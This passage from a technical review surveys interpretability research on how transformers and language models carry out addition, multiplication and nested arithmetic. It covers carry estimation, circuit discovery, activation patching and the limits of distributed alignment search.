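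On the facts and rules, groups of questions with higher ordering scores also had higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.71). Hou and colleagues did not remove any heads from LLaMA, so they did not establish that it uses the structure they recovered. The trees were also very shallow. Most had one level above the inputs, and none had more than two. None of the tasks involved nested arithmetic.

### Deep expressions and long ones

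Behavioural evidence hints that nesting is difficult in itself, apart from input length. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on nested brackets, then lengthened the input either by adding complete pairs side by side or by opening more brackets inside one another. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every case, but the model's error stayed low for side-by-side pairs and grew with depth.

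They also gave GPT-5.1 Instant, a pre-trained OpenAI model, ten long arithmetic expressions. It solved all five that chained shallow operations but only two of the five with brackets nested seven deep, even though the shallow ones had more terms. Schulz and colleagues rightly call this anecdotal, since if both kinds were equally hard, all three errors would fall on the deep expressions by chance about one time in twelve. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, solved all ten. Neither result shows what the models compute internally.

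### What a test of precedence would look like

The evidence that models represent nested structure comes mostly from probes and attention patterns. Comparisons with untrained networks help rule out that the probe or the network's design alone produces the score, but only an intervention can show that a network uses the structure. Among these studies of trees and brackets, only Hou and colleagues intervened on a model pre-trained on general text. They removed attention heads from GPT-2, but the model had to be fine-tuned for the task, which had almost no nesting.

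None of these experiments tests operator precedence, the rule that multiplication comes before addition. Such a test would clearly separate the two strategies of Hupkes and colleagues, because a simple running total fails on expressions like 2 + 3 × 4. The total reaches 5 after the 3, and the model would have to undo that addition once it read the multiplication sign.

The patching methods from earlier sections would suit this question well. Suppose researchers copy an activation from "7 + 5 × 2 =" into "2 + 3 × 4 =", whose answer is normally 14. If the activation carries the product, the answer should become 2 + 10 = 12. If it carries the finished result, the answer should become 17. Researchers could also use distributed alignment search to look for the product, as Feucht and colleagues did for the sum in Llama's calendar questions. If patching did not change the answer to 12 anywhere in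 the model, that would suggest the model reaches 14 without representing the product 3 × 4 as a separate quantity, perhaps through many neurons that each respond to some pattern in all three numbers.

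## How far do the explanations reach beyond short sums?

Most of the mechanisms researchers have traced combine two numbers into an answer that fits in one token. With longer numbers, a model has to write the answer over several tokens, starting with the leading digits, which can depend on carries from digits it hasn't written yet.

### Carrying from the right, writing from the left

People add long numbers from the right because each column can carry into the one on its left. Language models normally write the answer from the left, so they have to account for any carry that reaches the first digit before they write it. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,444 + 55,556 is 100,000. Changing the last digit of one input changes every digit of the answer.

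Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B copes with this in 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They summarise everything to the right of a column in one continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

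Wen and colleagues propose that Qwen estimates Φ with some noise and then rounds it down. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure) and Φ is 1.03, the estimate falls below 1 about 27 per cent of the time, making the digit one too low. When Φ is 1.51, this almost never happens. Qwen's errors fit the proposal, since they concentrate where Φ is close to a whole number, and the wrong digit is often off by one.

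The model's final-layer vectors form ten clusters, one for each digit, and each cluster divides further by the size of the carry. Most wrong answers lie in the gaps between clusters. Simple probes on a single vector could recover both the correct digit and the wrong one that Qwen was about to write. This is good evidence about where the errors come from. But Qwen's output digit is mostly fixed by the last layer, so we can learn little from the clusters about how earlier layers estimate Φ.

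### Numbers longer than those in training

A model that has learned a general procedure for addition should be able to add numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits and tested it on longer ones. The paper also trained a version whose input included a code for each number's size and its position on several circles. Additional training objectives for this version rewarded internal vectors that made digits and carries easy to read.

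| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With numerical training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads last digit of the first number | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Probe reads last digit of the second number | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Probe reads last digit of the sum | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Correct sums, up to 15 digits | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| Correct sums, 16 or 17 digits | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Correct sums, 18 or 19 digits | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The probe's 12.7 per cent accuracy on the sum's last digit is barely better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Yet the model with ordinary fine-tuning got most sums in its training range right, so it must have computed that digit, perhaps in a form or at a point that the probe missed. Numerical training helped with numbers one or two digits longer than those in the training range, but made almost no difference when they were three or four digits longer.

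So a better representation wasn't enough for the model to add numbers of any length. The experiment doesn't establish what was missing, because the probes used numbers below 1,000, while the failures involve numbers with at least 16 digits. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate trouble representing long numbers from trouble applying the procedure.

Lining up the digits seems to be part of the difficulty. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, Qwen3-0.6B got none of the sums with 23 or 24 digits right. Numerical training raised its accuracy on these sums to 10.4 per cent. Labelling each digit with its column raised it to 34.2 per cent, although the labels only show which digits belong together and give no information about carrying.

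### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

In multiplication, each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of input digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Column k of the answer then requires the total

ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1.

The digit is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry is ĉₖ/10 rounded down. In 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4, so the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the units digit of the answer depends on one product of digits, but the thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen products.

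In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on such four-digit problems. The networks wrote the units first, which makes carrying easier, but after ordinary training a network with two layers and four attention heads per layer still got only about 1 per cent of the answers right, although about 81 per cent of individual digits were correct. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. When the researchers changed one input digit at a time, the network's middle digits did not respond to all the inputs that the correct digits depend on. A network with 12 layers failed in the same way.

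One remedy was to train the network on worked solutions and gradually remove the working. At first, the training examples contained every partial product and running sum, such as "48 + 360 (408)" for 12 × 34. At each stage, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The same small network then got 100 per cent of new problems right without writing any steps.

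The other remedy used no written working. Bai and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the network if a linear regression could predict ĉₖ from the output of two attention heads in the second layer. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A network of this size can therefore represent a solution, but ordinary training gets stuck before finding it.

The network trained with disappearing steps works roughly as follows:

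1. In the first layer, each attention head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about the pair at an intermediate position.
2. When the network is about to write a digit, heads in the second layer collect the pairs needed for that column.
3. By that point, before the second layer's MLP, a linear probe can read ĉₖ.

The ten digits also lie on two parallel pentagons in the network's final vectors, one for even digits and one for odd. This arrangement combines a circle of period 5 with a direction of period 2, and both also occur in pre-trained models.

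This account doesn't explain how the model multiplies two digits. Bai and colleagues describe the heads as forming partial products, but a head's output is a weighted sum of two digit vectors, which contains both digits but not their product. The first layer's MLP presumably does the multiplying, since the total is readable before the second layer's MLP. Kantamneni and Tegmark left a similar gap in their account of GPT-J.

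Not every model fails, either. Bai and colleagues mention a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 per cent after another team fine-tuned it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the digits in a row. If the digit products are arranged in a grid, every step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This explains well why the task is hard for transformers, but it doesn't help a language model, which has to read its input as a row of tokens.

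*Beyond the Readout* found some evidence of similar intermediate totals in a pre-trained model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, when it multiplied a number below 100 by a single digit. In 47 × 6, the units total is 42 and the tens total is 24 plus the carried 4, or 28. Patching the units total had its clearest effect around layer 36, while patching the tens total had a weaker effect spread over later layers. Probes could estimate the product's rough size before they could identify it exactly. Gemma therefore seems to reach a product through several states at different depths, which makes multiplication harder to trace than addition.

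### Three numbers at once

Given 42 + 20 − 15, a model could add 42 and 20 at the position of the 20 and subtract 15 later. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai et al., 2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B needs such partial results for problems with numbers from 0 to 100.

For almost the first half of the layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere, so the vector for the 20 could contain nothing about the 42. In the next two layers, they let only the last token attend to the others. After that, every token could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the prompt.

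The restricted model worked surprisingly well. The table shows the full model's accuracy and the share of its correct answers that the restricted model also got right.

| Problem | Llama 3 8B, accuracy | Share kept | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
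| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |

So these models can add and subtract three numbers without computing a partial sum at an earlier position. They move the numbers to the last token in two layers, then do the remaining computation there without further input from other positions. This fits Feucht and colleagues' account of calendar questions, in which Llama also brings the inputs together at the last position around the middle of the network.

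The experiment shows that the model can work without computing partial sums earlier, but the intact model may still compute them. The model could also add A and B at the last token before it includes C. The restrictions reduce accuracy much more on multiplication, even with two numbers, so multiplication may depend on more exchange of information between positions. The poor result for A − B + C in Llama 3 is harder to interpret because the full model rarely gets those problems right.

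Older models may fail at problems with three numbers for a different reason. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found that GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12 per cent of such problems right. In 62 per cent of cases, the logit lens showed at most one of the three numbers at the last position, and they suggest that too little of the input reaches that position. But the lens also tended to show only one of the two numbers in ordinary sums, which this model does well, so a number that the lens doesn't show may still be present in another form.

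### Sums in words and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares how three Llama models handle the same operation on the same two numbers when it is written in symbols, as Python code or as a word problem. Linear probes could reliably read the answer from a consistent layer onwards in all three formats. This would be expected if a model turns each format into the same internal problem, but the probe result alone doesn't establish that the same neurons solve it.

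In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared whole circuits in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. For each of ten tasks, they estimated the importance of every connection between components and kept the top 2.5 per cent as its circuit. They then tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another.

The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" overlapped more than most pairs and had similar effects on other tasks. Spelling out the same expression in words without calculating it relied on a largely different circuit, so the task mattered more than whether the input was in numerals or words. Circuits for arithmetic generally did badly on grammar, and circuits for grammar generally did badly on arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues compare this with evidence from people, including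 patients with severe grammatical impairments who can still do nested arithmetic.

They also looked for shared structure where it seemed most likely. In one task, the model had to name the part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. In another, it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The circuit for each task could not do the other, so they found no sign of a single mechanism for parsing both expressions and sentences.

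The circuit for naming the first step was also a poor match for the one that calculates, and neither could fully perform the other's task. This was true even though all the Qwen3 models named the first step correctly every time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so almost every time. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may process several terms together instead of working through an expression step by step. Their experiment can't settle this, because answering a question about precedence may require different components from applying precedence in a calculation.

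The separation is also a matter of degree. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions could do some calculation. The researchers think this is because the fixed 2.5 per cent included unnecessary connections. In Qwen3-8B, choosing a smaller circuit for each task separated the tasks more clearly. Evidence about realistic word problems is weaker still, since the models got only 11 to 37 per cent of them right.

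### Sums in pictures

*Beyond the Readout* tests Gemma on additions and subtractions, presented both as text and as images of printed sums, with all numbers and answers below 100. It uses distributed alignment search in layer 43 of 48 to find the directions that carry the result. Patching 22 directions made Gemma write the intended answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the format and operation.

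Circles explain only a small part of this in Gemma. The 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier features recovered about 23 per cent of the effect and the other 11 recovered about 7 per cent. The full effect appeared only with all 22. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 most aligned directions recovered about 84 per cent. Moving the result directly along the circles made the intended number the top prediction in 52 per cent of cases in Llama, but in only about 5 per cent in Gemma, at every layer and position tested.

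So the circles that researchers have found in Llama don't establish the mechanism in other models, even those where circles are also visible. The cause of the difference is unclear, because Gemma splits numbers into digits while Llama 3 treats them as single tokens, and the two models also differ in training and design.

Gemma seems to arrange numbers similarly for text and images, but along different directions. Directions found with one format recovered, on average, 53.2 per cent of the effect when the researchers used them on the other format with the same operation. This rose to 91.4 per cent after the researchers fitted a rotation and a change of scale between the two sets of directions.

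The same experiments also showed how Gemma stores a digit it hasn't written yet. Of the 22 directions, 9 closely match those the output layer uses to choose a digit, and the other 13 have no direct effect on that choice. Suppose the values along the 9 directions come from a problem with the answer 52, and the values along the 13 come from one with the answer 57. Gemma writes 5 first, because both answers begin with it. In 77.6 per cent of such cases, its top prediction for the next digit then matched the answer that supplied the 13 directions, which here would be 7. Gemma has therefore largely worked out both digits before it writes the first. These directions show where Gemma stores the result, but not how it calculated it.

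### When the model writes out its working

Models solve harder problems by writing intermediate steps, but mechanistic studies have mostly excluded these steps. Mamidanna and colleagues chose problems that the model can answer in a single token, and the Gemma team switched off the model's thinking mode. It is therefore largely unknown how a model chooses its next step, retrieves an earlier result, or reaches an answer that its written steps do not support.

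Behavioural tests show that a model can reach the correct sum without following the given steps exactly. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, the prompt contains a rule for adding two numbers one column at a time, and the model has to write down the state after every column. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those had a fully correct record of the steps. A single slip counts as a failure, so some of the other 66 records may have been nearly right. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1, but its internal trace contained no such step.

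A model can also plan a calculation correctly and still get the wrong answer. The same researchers asked Qwen3-32B to write a formula for each of 214 school word problems and then apply it to a similar problem with new numbers. Its formula was correct for 191 problems. It solved 181 of the matching problems when the new numbers were ordinary, but only 90 when they came from a much wider range.

Bai and colleagues' multiplication network may show how a model could learn to skip steps. It was first trained on written working, which the training procedure deliberately removed a few tokens at a time until the network did the whole calculation internally. It is not known whether something similar happens when a large model trains on ordinary text, where some solutions show every step and others leave most of them out.

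These findings are far from explaining how the strongest current systems work on research-level mathematics. Solving a research problem involves deciding which ideas to try, carrying out long derivations and noticing when an approach has failed. The experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma trace only how a model computes one number from two or three others. Even the arithmetic in a frontier system's solution may happen outside the network, since Bai and colleagues note that some proprietary models may use tools to multiply long numbers.

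## What can each setting show, and what does it miss?

Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and look for its method in weights trained only for modular addition. Researchers can also run Llama on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. But they can't list all the other texts in which Llama has to add, such as word problems, code or citations like the one in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 to 1959. The neurons Llama uses to add in one text may also do something unrelated in another.

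Between these two settings are small networks that researchers train from scratch on ordinary multi-digit addition.

| | Network trained on modular addition | Network trained on multi-digit addition | Pre-trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 12,769, all testable | 10 billion for five-digit numbers | Any text that calls for a sum |
| Purpose of the weights | One task | One or two tasks | Everything in the training text |
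| Strongest checks so far | Replacing most neurons with a formula | Keeping only the proposed circuit; patching single carries | Patching between prompts and between tasks |
| Main gap | No words, digits or carries | Researchers choose the examples, including rare ones | Other prompts may use other mechanisms |

Researchers have full access to the modular-addition networks but still disagree about whether these networks use the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or versions of one more general method. Experiments on the weights can settle the details in dispute, such as what the first layer of neurons receives. For language models, researchers still disagree about whether the arithmetic follows one algorithm at all.

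### Small networks that learn to carry

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. Training covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions. The model had to output the answer from left to right, as a language model does.

Take the thousands digit of 54,321 + 77,779 = 132,100. According to Quirke and Barez, each head handles one column:

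- One head finds the last digit of the thousands column. 4 + 7 is 11, so this is 1.
- Another checks whether the hundreds column carries, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither. 3 + 7 is 10, so it carries.
- The remaining head checks whether the tens column carries, which matters only if the hundreds add up to 9.

The MLP then combines the results, here 1 plus the carry, to give 2. Quirke and Barez think it has memorised all 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but they did not test this. They also did not work out the slightly different method the network uses for the first two digits of the answer.

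Quirke and Barez predicted from this analysis that the network would do badly on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1,000, and then confirmed it. In this sum, the units carry, and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so the carry passes through both. The thousands digit therefore depends on the units, but the network computes it using only the digits down to the tens.

Their ablations are less complete. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the head for the column's own digit with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence for the first head's role, but sums without carries can't show much about the other two, which detect carries.

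Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both. Early networks failed on long chains of carries, which are rare in random sums, so they adjusted 60 per cent of the training examples to include more of the difficult cases. Twenty-nine of the 46 networks made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions.

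From these networks they derived an exact method that works from left to right. It labels each column 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, 1 if they add up to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. A U takes the label of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the labels are U, U and 1, so the 1 passes through both uncertain columns and becomes the first digit of the answer, 1,003.

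The researchers tested this in several ways:

- **Search.** A program looked in each network for components that attend to the right digits and act in the right order, then ablated them. It found the same set of sub-tasks in all 27 accurate networks that could add, although different heads did them in different networks.
- **Patching.** In four networks, changing only the carry that decides a digit changed exactly that digit of the answer.
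- **Keeping only the circuit.** In a five-digit network, the researchers kept 48 of 152 components, counting each position separately, and set the rest to their averages. The network kept 94 per cent of its accuracy on addition. With 48 random components, it kept none. A harsher form of ablation reduced the 94 per cent to 62.

The last test also showed that the circuit proposed for a network that adds and subtracts six-digit numbers was incomplete. The circuit kept only about 50 per cent of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37 per cent on those with negative answers. The search had missed a group of attention heads that deliver the borrowed 1, because the network still worked when any one of them was removed. Restoring about ten components raised both figures to at least 94 per cent. Ablating components one at a time can therefore miss part of a circuit even in a small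 network whose task is known exactly, and this could easily happen in a language model too.

Both studies treat adding two digits and keeping the last digit of the sum as a basic step. This is modular addition with p = 10, the kind of operation Nanda and colleagues explained with circles. So even a well-tested account of carrying may not explain how a network adds two digits.

### Why a language model may carry differently

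A language model learns under different conditions. Its training text contains few long chains of carries, and nobody adds enough of them to bring its errors close to zero. Llama 3 also reads up to three digits as one token, so its input doesn't split a short sum into digit columns. Quirke and colleagues say that language models use different, mixed methods, citing the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they don't claim that their results transfer.

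Pre-trained models and small networks seem to find the same sums difficult. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found errors where the carry potential is close to a whole number, as it is for the thousands digit of 555 + 448 (0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003). But Qwen's errors suggest a noisy estimate, while the small networks seem to make a sharp decision. When their carry signal is changed gradually, their output switches abruptly from one digit to another.

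### What the choice of prompts leaves out

Many studies use only problems whose answers fit in one token, which excludes models that write one digit at a time. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of shared tests for interpretability methods. Its search for arithmetic circuits left out Gemma and Qwen because they write one digit at a time, and tested only Llama 3.1 8B. The arithmetic comparisons by Rai and colleagues also all come from Llama.

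Many studies also discard prompts that the model gets wrong, because a patch meant to turn one correct answer into another is hard to interpret if the model can't produce either. But if a model has a reliable method for some sums and guesses the rest, the prompts that are kept will mostly show the reliable method. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gets 65 per cent of the benchmark's additions right and 43 per cent of its subtractions. Prompts that a model gets wrong can also be informative. Feucht and colleagues found the correct sum inside Llama on month questions that it answered incorrectly.

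The circuit a search finds can also depend on which of the remaining prompts researchers choose. According to *Certified Circuits*, replacing examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of prompt sets. In 43 pairs, the circuit found with each set also worked on the other set's prompts. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

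The arithmetic result is milder than the total suggests. Of the five arithmetic pairs, three worked in both directions and two in only one. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two did not work for three. This could be because Llama uses the same method for both and needs some extra components for the third number. Five pairs in one model are too few to show how much its method varies between kinds of sum.

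A faithful circuit can also mix two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by combining two unrelated tasks, sums and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, but the circuits found for each task separately were almost useless on the other task, scoring 0.12 and −0.17. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15 per cent belonged only to the arithmetic circuit, 55 per cent only to the box circuit, 28 per cent to both and 2 per cent to neither.

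Circuits with different connections can also work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a simple copying task. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and repeated each search three times. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated searches, but the parts that seemed specific to rare or common tokens also helped with other tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

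The control experiment used small transformers trained to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests being checked then detected the difference. So finding different heads is only weak evidence of a different mechanism, and a circuit's failure on other prompts is better evidence. But copying is much simpler than adding, and nobody has repeated this experiment with addition.

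A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Can a flexible enough map find any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search looks for a hypothesised variable by training a linear change of coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let this change of coordinates, which they call an alignment map, be any reversible function. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that both solve the task, some map will fit the algorithm to the network.

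Suppose someone claims that Llama adds a and b by first computing d = a − b, and then d + 2b. This method is odd but always gives the right answer. For 6 + 8, d is −2. If the claim is true, copying this d into "2 + 3 =" should change the answer from 5 to −2 + 2 × 3 = 4.

A sufficiently flexible map can make the patch succeed even if Llama never computes a difference. The proof assumes that every prompt produces a different vector and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some vector that makes Llama output it. The map can then in effect identify both prompts from their vectors, compute the answer, 4, itself, and supply a vector that makes Llama output 4.

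Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence about two people with the right name. With a flexible map, patching produced the predicted answers almost every time, even in models with random weights that couldn't do the task.

This argument does not directly undermine the results on Llama's sums, because those studies used linear maps. Although limited, a linear map can still pick out the plane in which a circle lies.

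Sutter and colleagues also found suggestive evidence in favor of linear maps, though they could not give a formal reason to prefer them. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model itself learned the task, whereas a flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

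Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs it was not trained on. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map did badly. The equivalent for arithmetic would be to leave some numbers out of training entirely, because new pairs of familiar numbers are an easier test. The study of Alpaca showed why such tests matter, since the directions found in a model with random weights failed them completely.

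Transfer between tasks is even harder to explain away. Feucht and colleagues trained their searches on sums and month questions separately, so a map that had only learned the right answers for its own task would be unlikely to turn the result of "6 + 8 =" into February.

### Looking for the carry in Llama

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues lets researchers compare methods on the same models and prompts, with a private test set to discourage tuning to the answers. Its arithmetic part has about 75,000 additions and subtractions of one- or two-digit numbers, in six wordings.

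One set of tests asks how well a method can find a circuit. For each method, the researchers built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and measured the faithfulness f of each. The score is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness,

∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. Zero is the best score. On Llama's arithmetic, the best methods scored 0.00, and choosing connections at random scored 0.75.

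This is an excellent result, but it is weak evidence about the smallest circuits, because they cover only a tiny part of the range of sizes. A method could have zero faithfulness at 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the connections and still score 0.00 after rounding.

The other set of tests measures whether a method can find a particular variable, which for addition is the carry. Adding the units digits produces a carry of 1 in 17 + 25 but no carry in 30 + 47. If Llama stores the carry separately, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

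Distributed alignment search found only faint signs of such a variable. With this method, Llama gave the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time on average across layers and 65 per cent at the best layer, while copying the whole vector reached 45 per cent at best. Given the test's design, a patch that changed nothing should produce the predicted answer about a quarter of the time. In Gemma 2, the search reached 35 per cent at best, and Mueller and colleagues describe those results as no better than chance.

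The method itself works in Llama on multiple-choice questions, where it reached 91 per cent for the position of the right answer and 100 per cent for its letter. Mueller and colleagues therefore suggest that these models either have no separate carry variable or store it in a non-linear form. They searched only at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, so they would also have missed a carry stored elsewhere.

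The first explanation fits several earlier findings. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that GPT-J's errors came from failing to carry, and a circle of period 100 gives the correct tens digit without a separate carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit, which doesn't require a carry either. If Llama adds in one of these ways, it differs from the networks that Quirke and colleagues trained, in which patching reveals a carry.

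The second explanation is harder to test. Mueller and colleagues hope that methods with more complex features will find the carry, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a flexible enough method could find a carry whether or not Llama uses one. To be convincing, a result would have to hold for numbers not used to train the search, and the same search would have to fail on a model with random weights.
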